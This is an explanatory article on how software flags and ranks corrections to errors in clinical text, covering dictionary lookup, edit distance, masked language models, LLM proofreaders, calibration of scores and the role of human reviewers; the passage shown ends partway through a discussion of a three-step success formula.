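# Human review of AI-suggested text corrections in medical records

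## Errors in medical records and how corrections are made

Clinicians type or dictate progress notes, imaging reports and discharge summaries, and other people rely on these documents to treat the patient, often without speaking to the author. Some of the wording is wrong. Software can search clinical text for probable mistakes and propose replacements. A hospital that installs it must either let the software make the changes or have a reviewer decide on them. The reviewer may be a clinician, a medical typist (a person who types or edits dictated clinical text, also called a medical transcriptionist) or someone else with suitable training.

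### One report, from dictation to the record

Dashti and Dashti (2024), in *Improving the quality of Persian clinical text with a novel spelling correction system*, describe how the imaging department of Imam Khomeini Hospital in Tehran produces its radiology reports. A radiologist dictates the findings, and a medical typist turns the dictation into text. The text is then reviewed and edited, and the final version enters the hospital information system. The process takes about 30 minutes on average. Dashti and Dashti regard much of the wait between typing and final confirmation as waste, and they built Persian spelling software that corrects words as the typist works.

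The number of errors in the hospital's ultrasound reports is uncertain. In the preprint of the same paper, Dashti and Dashti put the share of wrong words in 78,643 reports at 1.2 percent, or about four wrong words in an average report of 336 words. But in the tenth of the sentences they set aside for testing, only about 1.5 percent contained an error. At some 24 sentences to a report, that is roughly one wrong word in every three reports. The two counts differ about tenfold, so neither is safe to quote as the department's error rate. In both counts, strings not found in any dictionary outnumber real words used wrongly by four or five to one.

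Elsewhere, speech recognition software converts dictation to text. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, distinguish two arrangements. In "back-end" recognition, a transcriptionist edits the software's text, and the clinician then reviews and signs it. In "front-end" recognition, the clinician dictates straight into the record and edits the text without a transcriptionist. At the two American health systems in their back-end study, physicians received the edited text after a median of about an hour and signed it a median of 23 hours and 25 minutes later. This wait carries a risk because, as Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* points out, somebody may act on the unedited document before the correction arrives.

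Front-end speech recognition also removes a person who used to check the report. In the Radiological Society of North America's *Speech Recognition Technology Shows Promise for Better Radiology Reports*, Adam Flanders, a neuroradiologist in Philadelphia, recalls that departments used to rely on experienced transcriptionists to spot errors and omissions and send the report back before release. Without the transcriptionists, radiologists had to do all of that checking themselves.

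### Where the errors enter

Typing errors are the oldest source of mistakes in medical records. *MLM-based typographical error correction of unstructured medical texts for named entity recognition* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2022) sorts the common ones into four types: an extra letter ("randcom" for "random"), a missing letter ("randm"), a wrong letter ("randcm") and two letters in the wrong order ("randmo"). Nearly half of all errors in the Tehran test sentences were wrong letters. People also make typing errors when they correct a machine's text. One transcriptionist in Zhou and colleagues' sample typed "hom" for "him" while editing the speech software's output.

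Speech recognition software draws its output from a vocabulary of real words, so its mistakes are usually spelled correctly. Zhou and colleagues found "cereal high resolution anoscopy" where the physician had said "serial", and "DKA", a dangerous complication of diabetes, in place of "Dengue". An instruction to follow up in three to five days was transcribed as "neck veins are evaluated". A dictionary check would not catch any of these errors. Correction software can also introduce errors. Dashti and Dashti list wrong replacements by AutoCorrect features as one cause.

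AI drafting is the newest source of errors in medical records. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, typically with a large language model (LLM), a general text model that can also be asked to find errors and propose rewordings. In *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information*, Sun, Yim and colleagues (2025) use the term hallucination for incorrect content that an AI model generates and that looks plausible in its context, and they warn that it can add inaccurate details to clinical notes. A reviewer can correct a typing slip such as "hom" by restoring the intended word, but an invented symptom has no intended word behind it and can only be deleted. To do that, the reviewer has to know that nobody mentioned the symptom.

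### Kinds of error and what they can do to a patient

A non-word error is a misspelling that appears in no dictionary, such as "hom". A real-word error is a correctly spelled word that is not the one intended. Some real-word errors are everyday confusions, such as "form" for "from", but others change the medical meaning. Zhou and colleagues found "Verapamil 4 mg" in place of the physician's "Rapamune 4 mg". Rapamune is taken by transplant patients to prevent rejection, while verapamil is for blood pressure and heart rhythm. Readers can normally tell what word was meant when they see a non-word error, but a reader who does not know the patient has much less reason to question "Verapamil 4 mg".

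Omissions can be just as hard to notice. In one note from the same study, the physician listed allergies to furosemide, gabapentin, oxcarbazepine and yellow dye, but the speech software kept only the yellow dye. In another, the physician prescribed oxycodone, an opioid, every four hours "PRN", meaning as needed. The software dropped the "PRN", neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it, and the signed note called for a dose every four hours whether or not the patient was in pain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, also count it as an error when a radiologist describes a finding in the body of a report but leaves it out of the impression, the short conclusion that busy colleagues may read first.

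Medical records can also confuse left and right. Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies by Enhancing the Traditional Approach*, found this error in 120 of 10,000 X-ray reports from a Taiwanese hospital group. The rate was 1.47 percent in reports that covered several examinations and 0.57 percent in the others. Such a mistake can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side of the body, and the outcomes the paper cites from the literature include the removal of a patient's only working kidney.

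Wrong numbers in medical records, such as "70-year-old" for "17-year-old" or 5 cm for 5 mm, can kill. In 2008, when a 59-year-old woman with diabetes left Thomas Hospital in Alabama, her doctor dictated her prescription information by telephone. The orders were copied wrongly after the information was sent to India for processing, and staff at another hospital gave her ten times the insulin she needed. A judge ordered Thomas Hospital and three other firms to pay her family $140 million, which a hospital administrator called excessive (Associated Press, *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death*, 2012). The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes what appears to be the same case, with 80 units written for 8. In that account, a nurse took the details for the transfer from the transcribed discharge summary instead of the medication reconciliation document or the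 transfer order.

Adding or dropping a negation reverses the meaning of a statement while changing only a few letters. Zhou and colleagues cite a record that read "There is no distal biliary obstruction observed" when the physician had reported an obstruction of the bile duct. They also found "did agree" for "disagreed", about a patient's response to a recommendation, and "Adequate" for "Inadequate", about an examination meant to rule out a tumour. Radiologists tend to cite errors like these, but they may be fairly rare. A table in AuntMinnieEurope's *Speech recognition produces errors in breast reports* breaks down 99 major errors in breast imaging reports. Two were a missing or added "no" and two confused millimetres with centimetres, while 29 were substituted words, 19 were added words and 12 were omitted words. Software that caught only negation and unit errors would miss most of the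 major errors in that sample.

### Counting hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose a hospital runs an error-finding tool over 1,000 reports, of which 20 contain one error each. The tool flags 30 reports. Eighteen of the flags point to real errors, and 12 are false alarms (flags on correct text). The tool misses the other two errors.

Recall, which medical papers usually call sensitivity, is the share of real errors that the tool finds: 18 of 20, or 90 percent. Positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision, is the share of flags that point to real errors: 18 of 30, or 60 percent. F1 combines the two into one figure:

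F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 2 × 0.60 × 0.90 / 1.50, or 0.72. This formula gives precision and recall equal weight, which a hospital may not want, because missing an error in an insulin dose is more serious than flagging a comma needlessly.

Positive predictive value depends heavily on how rare errors are. In the example, the tool raises a false alarm on about 1.2 percent of correct reports. If the same tool checked 1,000 reports, half of them containing errors, it would flag 450 of the reports with errors and only about six of the correct ones, so its positive predictive value would rise to nearly 99 percent. Researchers often test on sets like this, with errors they have planted themselves. Weng and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on both a balanced set with planted errors and real reports. Its positive predictive value was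 0.979 on the balanced set but 0.219 on the real reports, where nearly four in five flags were false. Recall fell only from 0.953 to 0.889. Much of the drop in positive predictive value occurred because errors are rarer in real reports.

The radiology model in Chaudhari and Liu's *Application of a Domain-specific BERT for Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2022) also had low precision. On unaltered report conclusions, it caught 28 of 34 errors and correctly passed 1,521 of 1,728 error-free items. It wrongly flagged the other 207, so only about one flag in eight was right. Precision on real text can be higher. Using 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming, Wang and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.99 and a positive predictive value of 0.90 for Qwen3, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. Errors were more common there, in 4.6 percent of reports, and covered several types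 besides wrong sides, so the two sets of results can't be used to rank the models.

### Three ways a tool can act

Once a tool has flagged a word as a possible error, it can replace the word without asking anyone. This is called silent correction, and phones do it routinely. The Tehran software also works this way. It assembles a list of up to ten possible replacements, picks one by its own rules and passes on the altered text. Silent correction takes none of the reviewer's time, but a wrong guess can make an error harder to notice. "We counseled hom" looks odd, so a reader may notice the mistake and correct it. If software changes "hom" to "home", the misspelling becomes a real-word error, which the reader is more likely to miss.

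A tool can instead offer a single suggestion, which the reviewer accepts or rejects. Jae Ho Sohn, who worked on the model that Chaudhari and Liu describe, imagines a red flag that appears before signature and takes the radiologist one click. Chaudhari and Liu report that the model ranked the correct word first for 475 of 1,041 errors (45.6 percent), so a radiologist who saw only the top suggestion would see a wrong word more than half the time. Highlighting the location of an error is useful even when the suggestion is wrong, and some tools in use provide both. *RadCLARE*, which a hospital introduced in June 2023, marks errors in colour and displays suggested corrections once the radiologist has finalised a report.

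The remaining option is a ranked list of candidate words, each with a context score for how well it fits the surrounding text according to a language model. In an example from the Tehran preprint, a typist had written that an "intrarectal" mass was seen on the left side, where the intended word was "intraductal" (inside a duct). The software gave "intraductal" a score of 0.630 and "intrarectal" 0.034. A reviewer who saw both scores would learn that the model rated "intraductal" much higher, whereas a suggestion without scores would not show the size of the difference.

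Dashti and Dashti propose showing such lists to people, though their own software does not do so. In discussing errors that the software missed, including a report in which the typist had written "mass" for "intestine", they write that "we could present a list of the most probable candidates" with context scores to a human expert, who would select the most appropriate replacement. They did not test this. Their F1 scores, 90.0 percent for correcting non-word errors and 91.5 percent for real-word errors, come from automatic scoring of the software's own choices, and they report in their ethics statement that the study involved no human trials. The study therefore offers no evidence on whether an expert with a list would choose better than the software does alone, or how long the choosing would take.

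### What the typist knows and what the clinician knows

The proposal also leaves open who the "human expert" is. Correcting a text means making it match the source it is meant to report. That source may be the dictation, the image, the patient or an earlier record, and different people have access to each.

A medical typist who is unsure whether a radiologist said "intraductal" or "intrarectal" can replay the dictation and find out in seconds, without seeing the scan. When the recording is unintelligible, transcriptionists typically leave a marked blank for the physician to fill, as Patient Safety Solutions notes. But if the radiologist looked at a right knee and said "left", the typist will type "left", and replaying the recording will not reveal the error.

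The clinician has access to the image and the patient. A radiologist can look at the image again to see which knee it shows, and a ward physician may know that the patient takes Rapamune. But a day after dictating, the clinician may no longer clearly remember the exact words. With front-end speech recognition, the same person knows the clinical facts and remembers the wording, at least for a few minutes, but nobody else reads the text before it enters the record.

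Each research team counted only the errors it could detect from the sources it checked. Zhou and colleagues replayed the original audio at different speeds and consulted the patient's record to check the content, for instance where a drug order was partly inaudible. Weng and colleagues compared reports with the physicians' orders and counted ambiguous cases as correct, because confirming them would have required opening the images. The senior radiologists who set the standard for Wang and colleagues saw only the report text, so a fracture that the original radiologist had missed entirely could not count as an error.

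For *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Radiology Reports Associated With Speech Recognition Software* (2015), Ringler, Goss and Bartholmai had transcriptionists at the Mayo Clinic proofread reports that radiologists had already signed. The proofreaders classed an error as "material" if they could not readily work out the intended meaning from the report. This is a reasonable test for garbled text, but it would not catch a clear, grammatical sentence about the wrong kidney.

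## How software finds a suspect word and ranks the replacements

Spelling software has to find a suspect word, gather candidate replacements that resemble it and rank them. Most clinical systems that follow these steps date from before 2025, and LLMs now do much of the same work differently. The older method is still in use. *Context-aware KazRoBERTa with transformer-based candidate re-ranking for Kazakh spelling correction* (Azhibekova, Sultan and Baitenova, October 2026) describes a general-purpose corrector for Kazakh that follows the same steps. The older method also produces a context score for every candidate by default, which an LLM proofreader does not.

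### Looking words up in a dictionary

Software finds non-word errors by comparing each word with a dictionary and flagging any that are missing from it. Dashti and Dashti used a general Persian word list of 1,095,959 entries and a list of 10,332 ultrasound terms, which they compiled from the hospital's reports and a translated radiology dictionary. In one of their examples, a typist wrote مایغ for مایع ("fluid"), adding a dot to the last letter. The result is not a Persian word, so the software flags it.

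Dashti and Dashti give this step an F1 score of 100 percent. The figure is nearly true by definition, since a non-word error is a string that the dictionary lacks. In practice, lookup also flags correct words that the dictionary lacks. Dziadek, Henriksson and Duneld, in *Improving Terminology Mapping in Clinical Text with Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction*, tested dictionary lookup on two kinds of Swedish text. In medical journal articles to which they had added errors, 99 percent of the flagged words were errors. A senior physician reviewed 571 words flagged in real patient notes and judged 55 percent correctly spelled and 39 percent misspelled, leaving 6 percent undecided. About a fifth of the flagged words were abbreviations, and nearly as many were compounds, which Swedish writers coin freely.

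Part of that gap exists because errors were far more common in the journal articles, where Dziadek and colleagues had introduced misspellings into 15 percent of the words. Clinical notes are also harder to correct because clinicians abbreviate and improvise in ways that journal editors do not allow.

A bigger dictionary reduces these false alarms, but it also gives the software more wrong words to propose. In the Swedish notes, around 42 percent of the wrong replacements came from the word list the researchers drew from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue of clinical terms.

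### Masking words to find real-word errors

Dictionary lookup misses every real-word error, so the software also needs a way to check whether a word belongs in its sentence. Dashti and Dashti used a masked language model. Developers train such a model by hiding words in a large body of text and adjusting the model until it predicts them well from the words on both sides. They trained their Persian model on about 1.7 million sentences from ultrasound reports, after correcting the errors in them. It has 110 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than a current LLM.

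The software hides each word of a sentence in turn, and the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. The software then picks out the words spelled similarly to the typed word. If any of them is more probable than the typed word, the software flags the typed word as an error.

In the "intrarectal" example, the scores of 0.630 for "intraductal" and 0.034 for "intrarectal" are the model's probabilities for the hidden word. In Persian spelling, the typist's word has one wrong letter and one missing letter, so "intraductal" is close enough to count as a candidate. The software flags "intrarectal" because "intraductal" has a higher score, in this case about 18 times higher. Under the rule as Dashti and Dashti describe it, the size of the gap doesn't matter, so a score of 0.035 against 0.034 would have triggered the same flag.

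This procedure has two weaknesses. The software does not flag a wrong word that fits the sentence better than the right one, as happened with "mass" in place of "intestine". It also moves on to the next sentence once it has flagged and replaced one word, so a false alarm early in a sentence leaves the rest unchecked.

### Gathering candidates by edit distance

Edit distance measures how close two words are in spelling. The usual version, Damerau-Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of changes that turn one word into the other, where each change inserts, deletes or replaces one letter, or swaps two neighbouring letters. "Hom" is one edit from "him", and "lugns" is one edit from "lungs" because a swap counts as one change.

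The software collects every dictionary word within a chosen number of edits of the typed word. In the Persian system, a limit of one edit produced about three candidates on average, and a limit of two produced about 15. Among the errors in the test sentences, 86.1 percent were one edit away from the right word, 13.7 percent were two edits away and 2.1 percent were further off. (The published shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.) Allowing a second edit therefore adds the right word to the candidates for roughly one more error in seven, but leaves five times as many candidates to sort through. Dashti and Dashti stopped at two because the number of combinations grows sharply at three.

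Dziadek and colleagues tested the simplest method, which picks the dictionary word nearest to the misspelling, on the journal articles with planted errors. Raising the maximum distance from one edit to three increased the share of errors it repaired from 15 to 26 percent, but lowered the share of its corrections that were right from 69 to 58 percent.

Edit distance works better for typing errors than for errors based on how a word sounds. In *Unsupervised Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of English and Dutch Clinical Free-Text*, Fivez, Šuster and Daelemans (2017) therefore also compared words by sound. They converted each word to a code that roughly represents its consonant sounds, so that "antibiotic" became ANTPTK, and added words whose codes differed by no more than one edit to the list of candidates. This helps when a writer spells a drug name as it sounds. Speech recognition errors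 can differ much more from the intended word. "Verapamil" is five edits from "Rapamune", so if speech recognition substitutes one of these names for the other, a system with a limit of two edits would never propose the drug the physician named.

Any ranking method can only choose among the candidates it receives. Azhibekova and colleagues list this as a limitation of their system, which takes its candidates from a list of 174,100 Kazakh word forms and includes only those within two edits of the suspect word.

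### The noisy-channel formula

Once it has the candidates, the software needs to weigh two kinds of evidence: how much a candidate looks like the typed word, and how well it fits the sentence. The standard way to combine them treats the typed word as the intended word after it has passed through a "noisy channel", such as a hurried typist, that sometimes garbles it. The best candidate is the one that maximises

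P(typed word | candidate) × P(candidate | context)

The vertical bar means "given". The left factor is the probability that someone who meant the candidate would type what is on the page. When the page reads "lugns", this is high for "lungs" and very low for "kidneys". The right factor is the probability that the candidate would appear here, given only the surrounding words.

The goal is to estimate the probability of the candidate given both the typed word and the context. Bayes' rule turns this into the product above, provided that the slip depends only on the intended word and not on the words around it. Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar (2022), in *Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction of Clinical Text via Conditional Independence*, defend this assumption on the grounds that most misspellings come from typing, sound-alike words and mispronunciation, which have little to do with the neighbouring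 words. That is reasonable for typed text but doubtful for speech recognition, where the software chooses its output partly by how well each word follows the last, so its mistakes tend to fit their surroundings.

Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar kept the left-hand factor very simple. They set it proportional to e^(−5d), where d is the edit distance, so each extra edit divides a candidate's score by about 148. A candidate that is one edit further away can still win, but only if the context makes it more than 148 times as probable. (Their software also adjusts for word length, which this arithmetic leaves out.)

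In their example, a report describes an opacity "in the lower lobes of the lugns". Both "lungs" and "lugs" are one edit away, so the left-hand factor is the same for both and the context determines which ranks first. In another case, the writer meant "prostatectomy" (removal of the prostate), but the misspelled word was closer to "proctectomy" (removal of the rectum). The context score for "prostatectomy" was high enough to rank it first.

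Neither context nor edit distance works well alone. When Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar ranked words by context only, they recovered the intended word for about 37 percent of the misspellings in a set of intensive-care notes, because many different words can make sense in the same place in a sentence. Adding edit distance raised this to about 93 percent, and also restricting the output to dictionary words raised it to about 96 percent.

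### How much the context adds

Older systems ranked replacements by how common each word was overall rather than by how well it fit the context. Fivez and colleagues describe a note about a patient who was "now goint to be intubated". A frequency-based system chose "point", because "point" is more common than "going" in intensive-care records. Such a system also corrects "enemia" the same way everywhere, although the writer may mean "anemia" in a sentence about iron deficiency and "enema" in one about injected fluid.

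Examples like these turned out to be rare. On 873 English misspellings, the context method of Fivez and colleagues put the right word first in 88.2 percent of cases, and their own version of the frequency method did so in 87.9 percent, a difference of three misspellings. On Dutch notes, the frequency method did better, with 79.7 percent against 76.5 percent for the context method. Most non-words look so much like one common word that context adds little.

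Later models made better use of context. Lee and colleagues, who corrected deliberately inserted typing errors, report that context raised their F1 score by about 5 percent in medical abstracts and 9 percent in surgical pathology records. In the Kazakh system, ranking by context raised the share of fully corrected sentences from 80.2 to 84.1 percent, and the complete scoring formula raised it to 85.8 percent. The gain was largest for errors that removed information, with accuracy on words with a dropped letter rising from 60.8 to 82.5 percent. Accuracy on a regular confusion between Kazakh and Russian letters was already 97.2 percent and rose by less than two percentage points. Azhibekova and colleagues tested only on artificial errors, so the size of these gains in ordinary writing is unknown.

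For real-word errors, context is indispensable, but the left-hand factor matters too, and the Persian rule for flagging them leaves it out. Under the full formula, the typed word is itself a candidate, and a strong one, because people usually type what they mean. Suppose that two words in every 1,000 come out as some other real word, which is the rate Dashti and Dashti give for their reports, and that such a slip is equally likely to produce any of 15 similar words. The two explanations of "intrarectal" then score as follows:

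The typist meant "intrarectal": 0.998 × 0.034 ≈ 0.034

The typist meant "intraductal": (0.002 / 15) × 0.630 ≈ 0.00008

On these assumptions, the formula would keep "intrarectal" by a margin of about 400 to 1. The context would have to favour "intraductal" by about 7,500 to 1 to overturn the typed word, but the model's scores favour it by only 18 to 1. The typist had meant "intraductal", so the cautious formula would have missed a real error. A better model would have scored "intrarectal" far below 0.034, because a breast ultrasound report, for instance, would hardly ever describe an intrarectal mass. The Persian system's flagging rule caught the error because it requires so little evidence, so it should also raise many false alarms on correct text.

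### Three ways to score a candidate

Fivez and colleagues used word embeddings to score how well each candidate fits the surrounding words. An embedding represents a word as a list of numbers (300 in their case), and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The software adds up the lists for up to nine words on each side of the misspelling, giving nearer words more weight. It then measures how closely each candidate's list points in the same direction as the total (their cosine similarity) and divides the result by the edit distance. One weakness is that each spelling has only one list, whatever the word means in a given sentence. The Dutch word "polsen" can mean "wrists" or "to sound someone out", and the software failed to restore it in a note that used the rarer sense.

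Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar's model reads the surrounding text and spells out the replacement letter by letter. At each letter, the software keeps the best 30 or 300 partial words and drops any that could not become a dictionary word. It can therefore produce a drug name that hardly ever appeared in its training text, which a model with a fixed vocabulary might not include. On the same 873 misspellings, after a doctor found 30 of the labels wrong, this model ranked the right word first in 96.6 percent of cases, against 92.1 percent for a rerun of Fivez and colleagues' method.

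It scored much lower on health questions written by the public, at 69.5 percent, although an existing spelling tool for such questions scored only 54.7 percent. A larger version of the model did better on hospital notes and slightly worse on the public's questions. Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar suspect that the larger model was fitted too closely to the vocabulary of the notes.

Dashti and Dashti combined their masked model with a method that compares words by letter shape. Many Persian letters differ only in their dots, and typists confuse them. The method, PERTO (short for Persian Orthography Matching), sorts the alphabet into 14 groups of similar-looking letters and gives each group a one-character code. A word's PERTO code strings together the codes for its letters. The word for "fluid" and its misspelling with the extra dot both have the code A0D7, because their last letters belong to the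 same group.

The software keeps the ten candidates with the highest context scores and checks whether any of them has the same PERTO code as the typed word. If any do, it picks the one with the highest context score among them, even if a candidate with a different code scores higher. If none do, it picks the candidate with the highest context score overall. The software has to rely on this last rule for every error that adds or drops a letter, because the codes of the typed and intended words then differ in length. The rule also applies to "intrarectal", which is one letter shorter than "intraductal" in Persian, so letter shapes did not affect that correction.

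Dashti and Dashti describe these rules in their text, but the preprint's pseudocode differs. It deletes every candidate whose code does not match, which would leave no candidates when the error is a dropped letter. A hospital rebuilding the system would have to follow the text.

### What the Persian results measure

Dashti and Dashti tested the system on 188,963 sentences, a tenth of those in the 78,643 reports. Its F1 scores were 90.0 percent for non-word errors and 91.5 percent for real-word errors. Without PERTO, the letter-shape codes, they fell to 88.9 and 90.0 percent. An earlier Persian system based on four-word sequences scored 74.6 percent on non-word errors in the same test. Dashti and Dashti could not reproduce the 90.2 percent that its developers had reported.

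The test left out some of the hardest cases. Dashti and Dashti removed errors that were three or more edits from the right word, about 2 percent of the total. They also removed sentences with more than one error, because the software can handle only one per sentence. These made up 0.8 percent of all sentences, while about 1.5 percent of sentences had any error. The test therefore excluded a little over half of the faulty sentences if the 1.5 percent was counted before the removal, or about a third if it was counted after. The paper does not make clear which. An error is harder to correct when another one nearby has altered the context, so performance on unselected reports is probably lower than the published scores.

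The real-word figures are also puzzling because the system scored higher for correcting errors (91.5 percent, with recall of 92.2 percent) than for detecting them (90.6 percent, with recall of 91.1 percent). Software cannot correct an error it has not detected, so correction should never score higher when both figures cover the same errors. Dashti and Dashti do not explain the difference. They may have scored correction only on errors already known to be there. In that case, the system would both find and fix about 84 percent of real-word errors.

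The 90.2 percent precision for detecting real-word errors is also hard to reconcile with a flagging rule that requires so little evidence. If the figure covers all the test sentences, the software raised only about 54 false alarms in roughly 2.6 million words. If it covers only sentences that contained an error, it is a poor guide to how often a typist would see a false alarm in daily work. Dashti and Dashti do not specify which sentences they counted.

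### What an LLM proofreader returns

An LLM needs neither a dictionary nor a limit on edit distance. A developer gives it the whole report with an instruction to find errors, and it typically returns the doubtful passage, a rewrite and a reason. For a transplant patient's note, it might quote "Verapamil 4 mg" and propose "Rapamune 4 mg", even though the names are five edits apart, because the dose and the patient's history fit Rapamune. The rewrite can also restore a missing phrase or resolve a contradiction between two paragraphs, which a system that only swaps one word for another cannot do.

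On real radiology reports, the share of flags that were right ranged from about a fifth for GPT-4o in the 2025 study by Weng and colleagues to nine in ten for Qwen3 in the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues. LLMs may do worse in smaller languages. Azhibekova and colleagues cite a benchmark of 160 Kazakh sentence pairs on which seven LLMs struggled with spelling, though newer models may do better.

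A rewrite gives the reviewer more to check than a single replaced word. An LLM may adjust the grammar or change a second phrase while correcting the first, so the software has to compare the two versions and mark every difference. The reason the LLM gives can help, because it points to something the reviewer can verify, such as the transplant. But it does not show how the model arrived at the suggestion, and a wrong suggestion can come with a fluent explanation.

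The LLM's answer also lacks a context score. A masked model works by scoring words, so it produces a score for every candidate, but with an LLM the developer has to obtain the confidence separately. The simplest way is to have the model state a number, such as "90 percent sure", but that number is generated text and may not match how often the model is right. Some LLMs also provide the probability of each word they produce. This measures how likely the wording was, so a sound correction can score low just because there were several good ways to phrase it. A third method is to run the same report several times and count how often the same flag comes back. This multiplies the computing required, and a mistake that the model makes every time will receive a high confidence score.

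A developer can also have an LLM propose several alternatives, ranked from best to worst. The list looks like one from an older system, but the alternatives have no scores unless the developer adds them by one of these methods.

### When the right word is not first

Top-1 accuracy is the share of errors for which the software ranks the right word first. Top-k accuracy is the share for which the right word is among the first k candidates. The difference between the two is the maximum gain from showing k candidates instead of one.

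If the software ranks the right word first for 80 of 100 misspelled words, second to fifth for another 12, and leaves it off the list for the remaining eight, its top-1 accuracy is 80 percent and its top-5 accuracy is 92 percent. Showing a reviewer five candidates instead of one lets them pick the right word in at most 12 more cases. For the 80, the other four candidates only add reading. For the eight, every candidate is wrong, and the reviewer has to notice this and type the right word.

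Published top-1 figures for medical text vary widely:

| Ranking method | Test material | Right word ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Hunspell, a standard spell checker, tested by Fivez and colleagues | 873 misspellings in intensive-care notes | 52.7% |
| Word embeddings, Fivez and colleagues | The same 873 | 88.2% |
| Letter-by-letter model, Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar | The same 873, with corrected labels | 96.6% |
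| Letter-by-letter model, Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar | 574 misspellings in the public's health questions | 69.5% |
| Three-word sequences, Dziadek and colleagues | 222 misspellings in Swedish notes | About 70% |
| Radiology model, Chaudhari and Liu | 1,041 errors in radiology reports | 45.6% |

Top-k figures are much harder to find. Fivez and colleagues; Kim, Weiss and Ravikumar; and Dziadek and colleagues all scored only the first choice. So did Dashti and Dashti, although their software holds ten candidates in memory when it chooses. They could have counted how often the right word was among those ten without involving any typists.

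The results of Fivez and colleagues imply a top-k accuracy of no more than 95.2 percent for their original software. It got 103 of the 873 misspellings wrong. When they added the right words that had been missing from the dictionary, 42 of those failures disappeared, so the original software could not have offered the right word in those cases on a list of any length. A list could have included the right word for at most the other 61 failures, or 7 percent of all the misspellings.

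In the Kazakh study, the system corrected 95.6 percent of the wrong words, compared with an "oracle upper bound" of 97.8 percent. Azhibekova and colleagues do not define the oracle. If they mean a perfect chooser working from the same candidates, then even a flawless reviewer with the full list would gain only 2.2 percentage points.

A list therefore helps little where the first choice is nearly always right. The letter-by-letter model failed on only 30 of the 873 misspellings in hospital notes. It failed on 175 of 574 in the public's questions, and the radiology model of Chaudhari and Liu did even worse. A list could help much more in these cases, if it includes the right word.

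### What a context score means

A score of 0.630 beside "intraductal" means a 63 percent chance that the radiologist said that word only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 63 percent of all suggestions scored near 0.63 are right. A reviewer may well read the score that way even if it isn't calibrated.

Dashti and Dashti's scores instead measure how well each word in the model's vocabulary would fill the gap, and they add up to 1. "Intraductal" and "intrarectal" together take 0.664. The remaining 0.336 goes to other words, many of which look nothing like what the typist wrote. If the software counted only these two words, the score for "intraductal" would rise to 0.949. If it also allowed for how seldom people type one real word in place of another, as in the calculation above, the score would drop to about 0.002. The software can therefore show 63 percent, 95 percent or a fraction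 of 1 percent for the same model output, depending on what the developer chose to measure.

Other systems produce scores that are not probabilities. Lee and colleagues take a weighted average of a word's frequency and its fit with the context. Azhibekova and colleagues take a weighted sum of context, edit distance and frequency, but do not report the three weights. Changing the weights would change every score on the screen but not how likely any candidate is to be right. They also do not say how the software scores a long word that the model splits into several fragments, which is common with medical terms.

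Cosine similarity is especially easy to misread because it usually falls between 0 and 1 and looks like a percentage. Kim, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity-Based Unsupervised Spelling Correction Using BioWordVec*, used it to correct the names of bacteria in Korean laboratory reports. The 12 misspellings their software corrected had similarities of 0.83 to 0.95 with the right word, and the four it left alone had similarities of 0.42 to 0.71. This split mostly reflects the cut-off of 0.80 that the researchers had set in advance. One of the four was "ferentum", which had a similarity of only 0.47 with "fermentum", although it is missing just one letter and a microbiologist would probably recognise it at once.

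A hospital can check calibration with its own records. It would collect past suggestions, have someone use the source to determine the right word for each, and group the suggestions by score. If 200 suggestions had scores between 0.6 and 0.7, about 130 should be right. If 180 were right, the scores in that range are too low, and the software could display 0.9 instead. The results apply only to the kind of text checked, so a new department or dictation system would need its own check. An LLM's stated confidence needs to be checked in the same way.

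None of the teams that built these ranking systems, including Dashti and Dashti, reports such a check. Their scores may still rank the candidates usefully, since ranking requires only that better candidates score higher. But a hospital that wants to use a score as a threshold, for instance to make corrections silently when the score is above 0.9, needs to know how often suggestions above that level are wrong.

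## Errors the software does not flag

In one of the Tehran ultrasound reports, the radiologist had seen intestine around the patient's right testis, which usually means that a hernia has reached the scrotum. The medical typist typed "mass" instead of "intestine", so the report suggested a possible tumour. In Persian the two words, توده and روده, differ only in their first letter. Dashti and Dashti found this error while reviewing their software's mistakes. The software did not flag it because "mass" had a higher context score in that sentence than "intestine".

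### Would a list have caught it?

The software did not flag "mass", so the ranked list that Dashti and Dashti propose could have helped the reviewer catch this error only if such lists also open at unflagged words.

The hospital could instead have the software list candidate corrections for every word. The reviewer would then have to read about 5,000 candidates per report, since an average report has 336 words and each word would have about 15 candidates. The list for this word would have ranked the error above "intestine". The software's letter-shape codes would not have helped either, because the first letters of the two words belong to different groups.

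The sentence contained no other evidence for a reviewer who distrusted the scores, because both versions are grammatical and describe findings that radiologists do see. The typist could have determined which was correct by replaying the dictation, and the radiologist by looking at the image. A reviewer without the recording or the image could only guess which finding is more common, and the context score already reflects how common each one is.

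The same scores would also do harm when the typist gets the word right. Because the software hides each word before scoring it, "mass" scores higher than "intestine" in this sentence whichever was typed. Under the rule that Dashti and Dashti describe, the software would flag a correctly typed "intestine" and replace it with "mass", or with another similar word that scored even higher. A better language model might not help, because if radiologists describe masses near a testis more often than bowel, a model that predicts their wording well will still score "mass" higher.

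Dashti and Dashti write that such misses happened "in a few cases" but give no count. Overall, their software missed 8.9 percent of the real-word errors in its test, or roughly 50 errors. They do not report how many of these fit the sentence too well, as "mass" did, and how many the software never reached because of an earlier false alarm.

### Three steps to a correction

For a list to fix an error, the software has to flag the word, the list has to contain the right word, and the reviewer has to pick it. The overall success rate is the product of the three:

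share of errors fixed through the list = share flagged × share with the right word listed × share where the reviewer picks it

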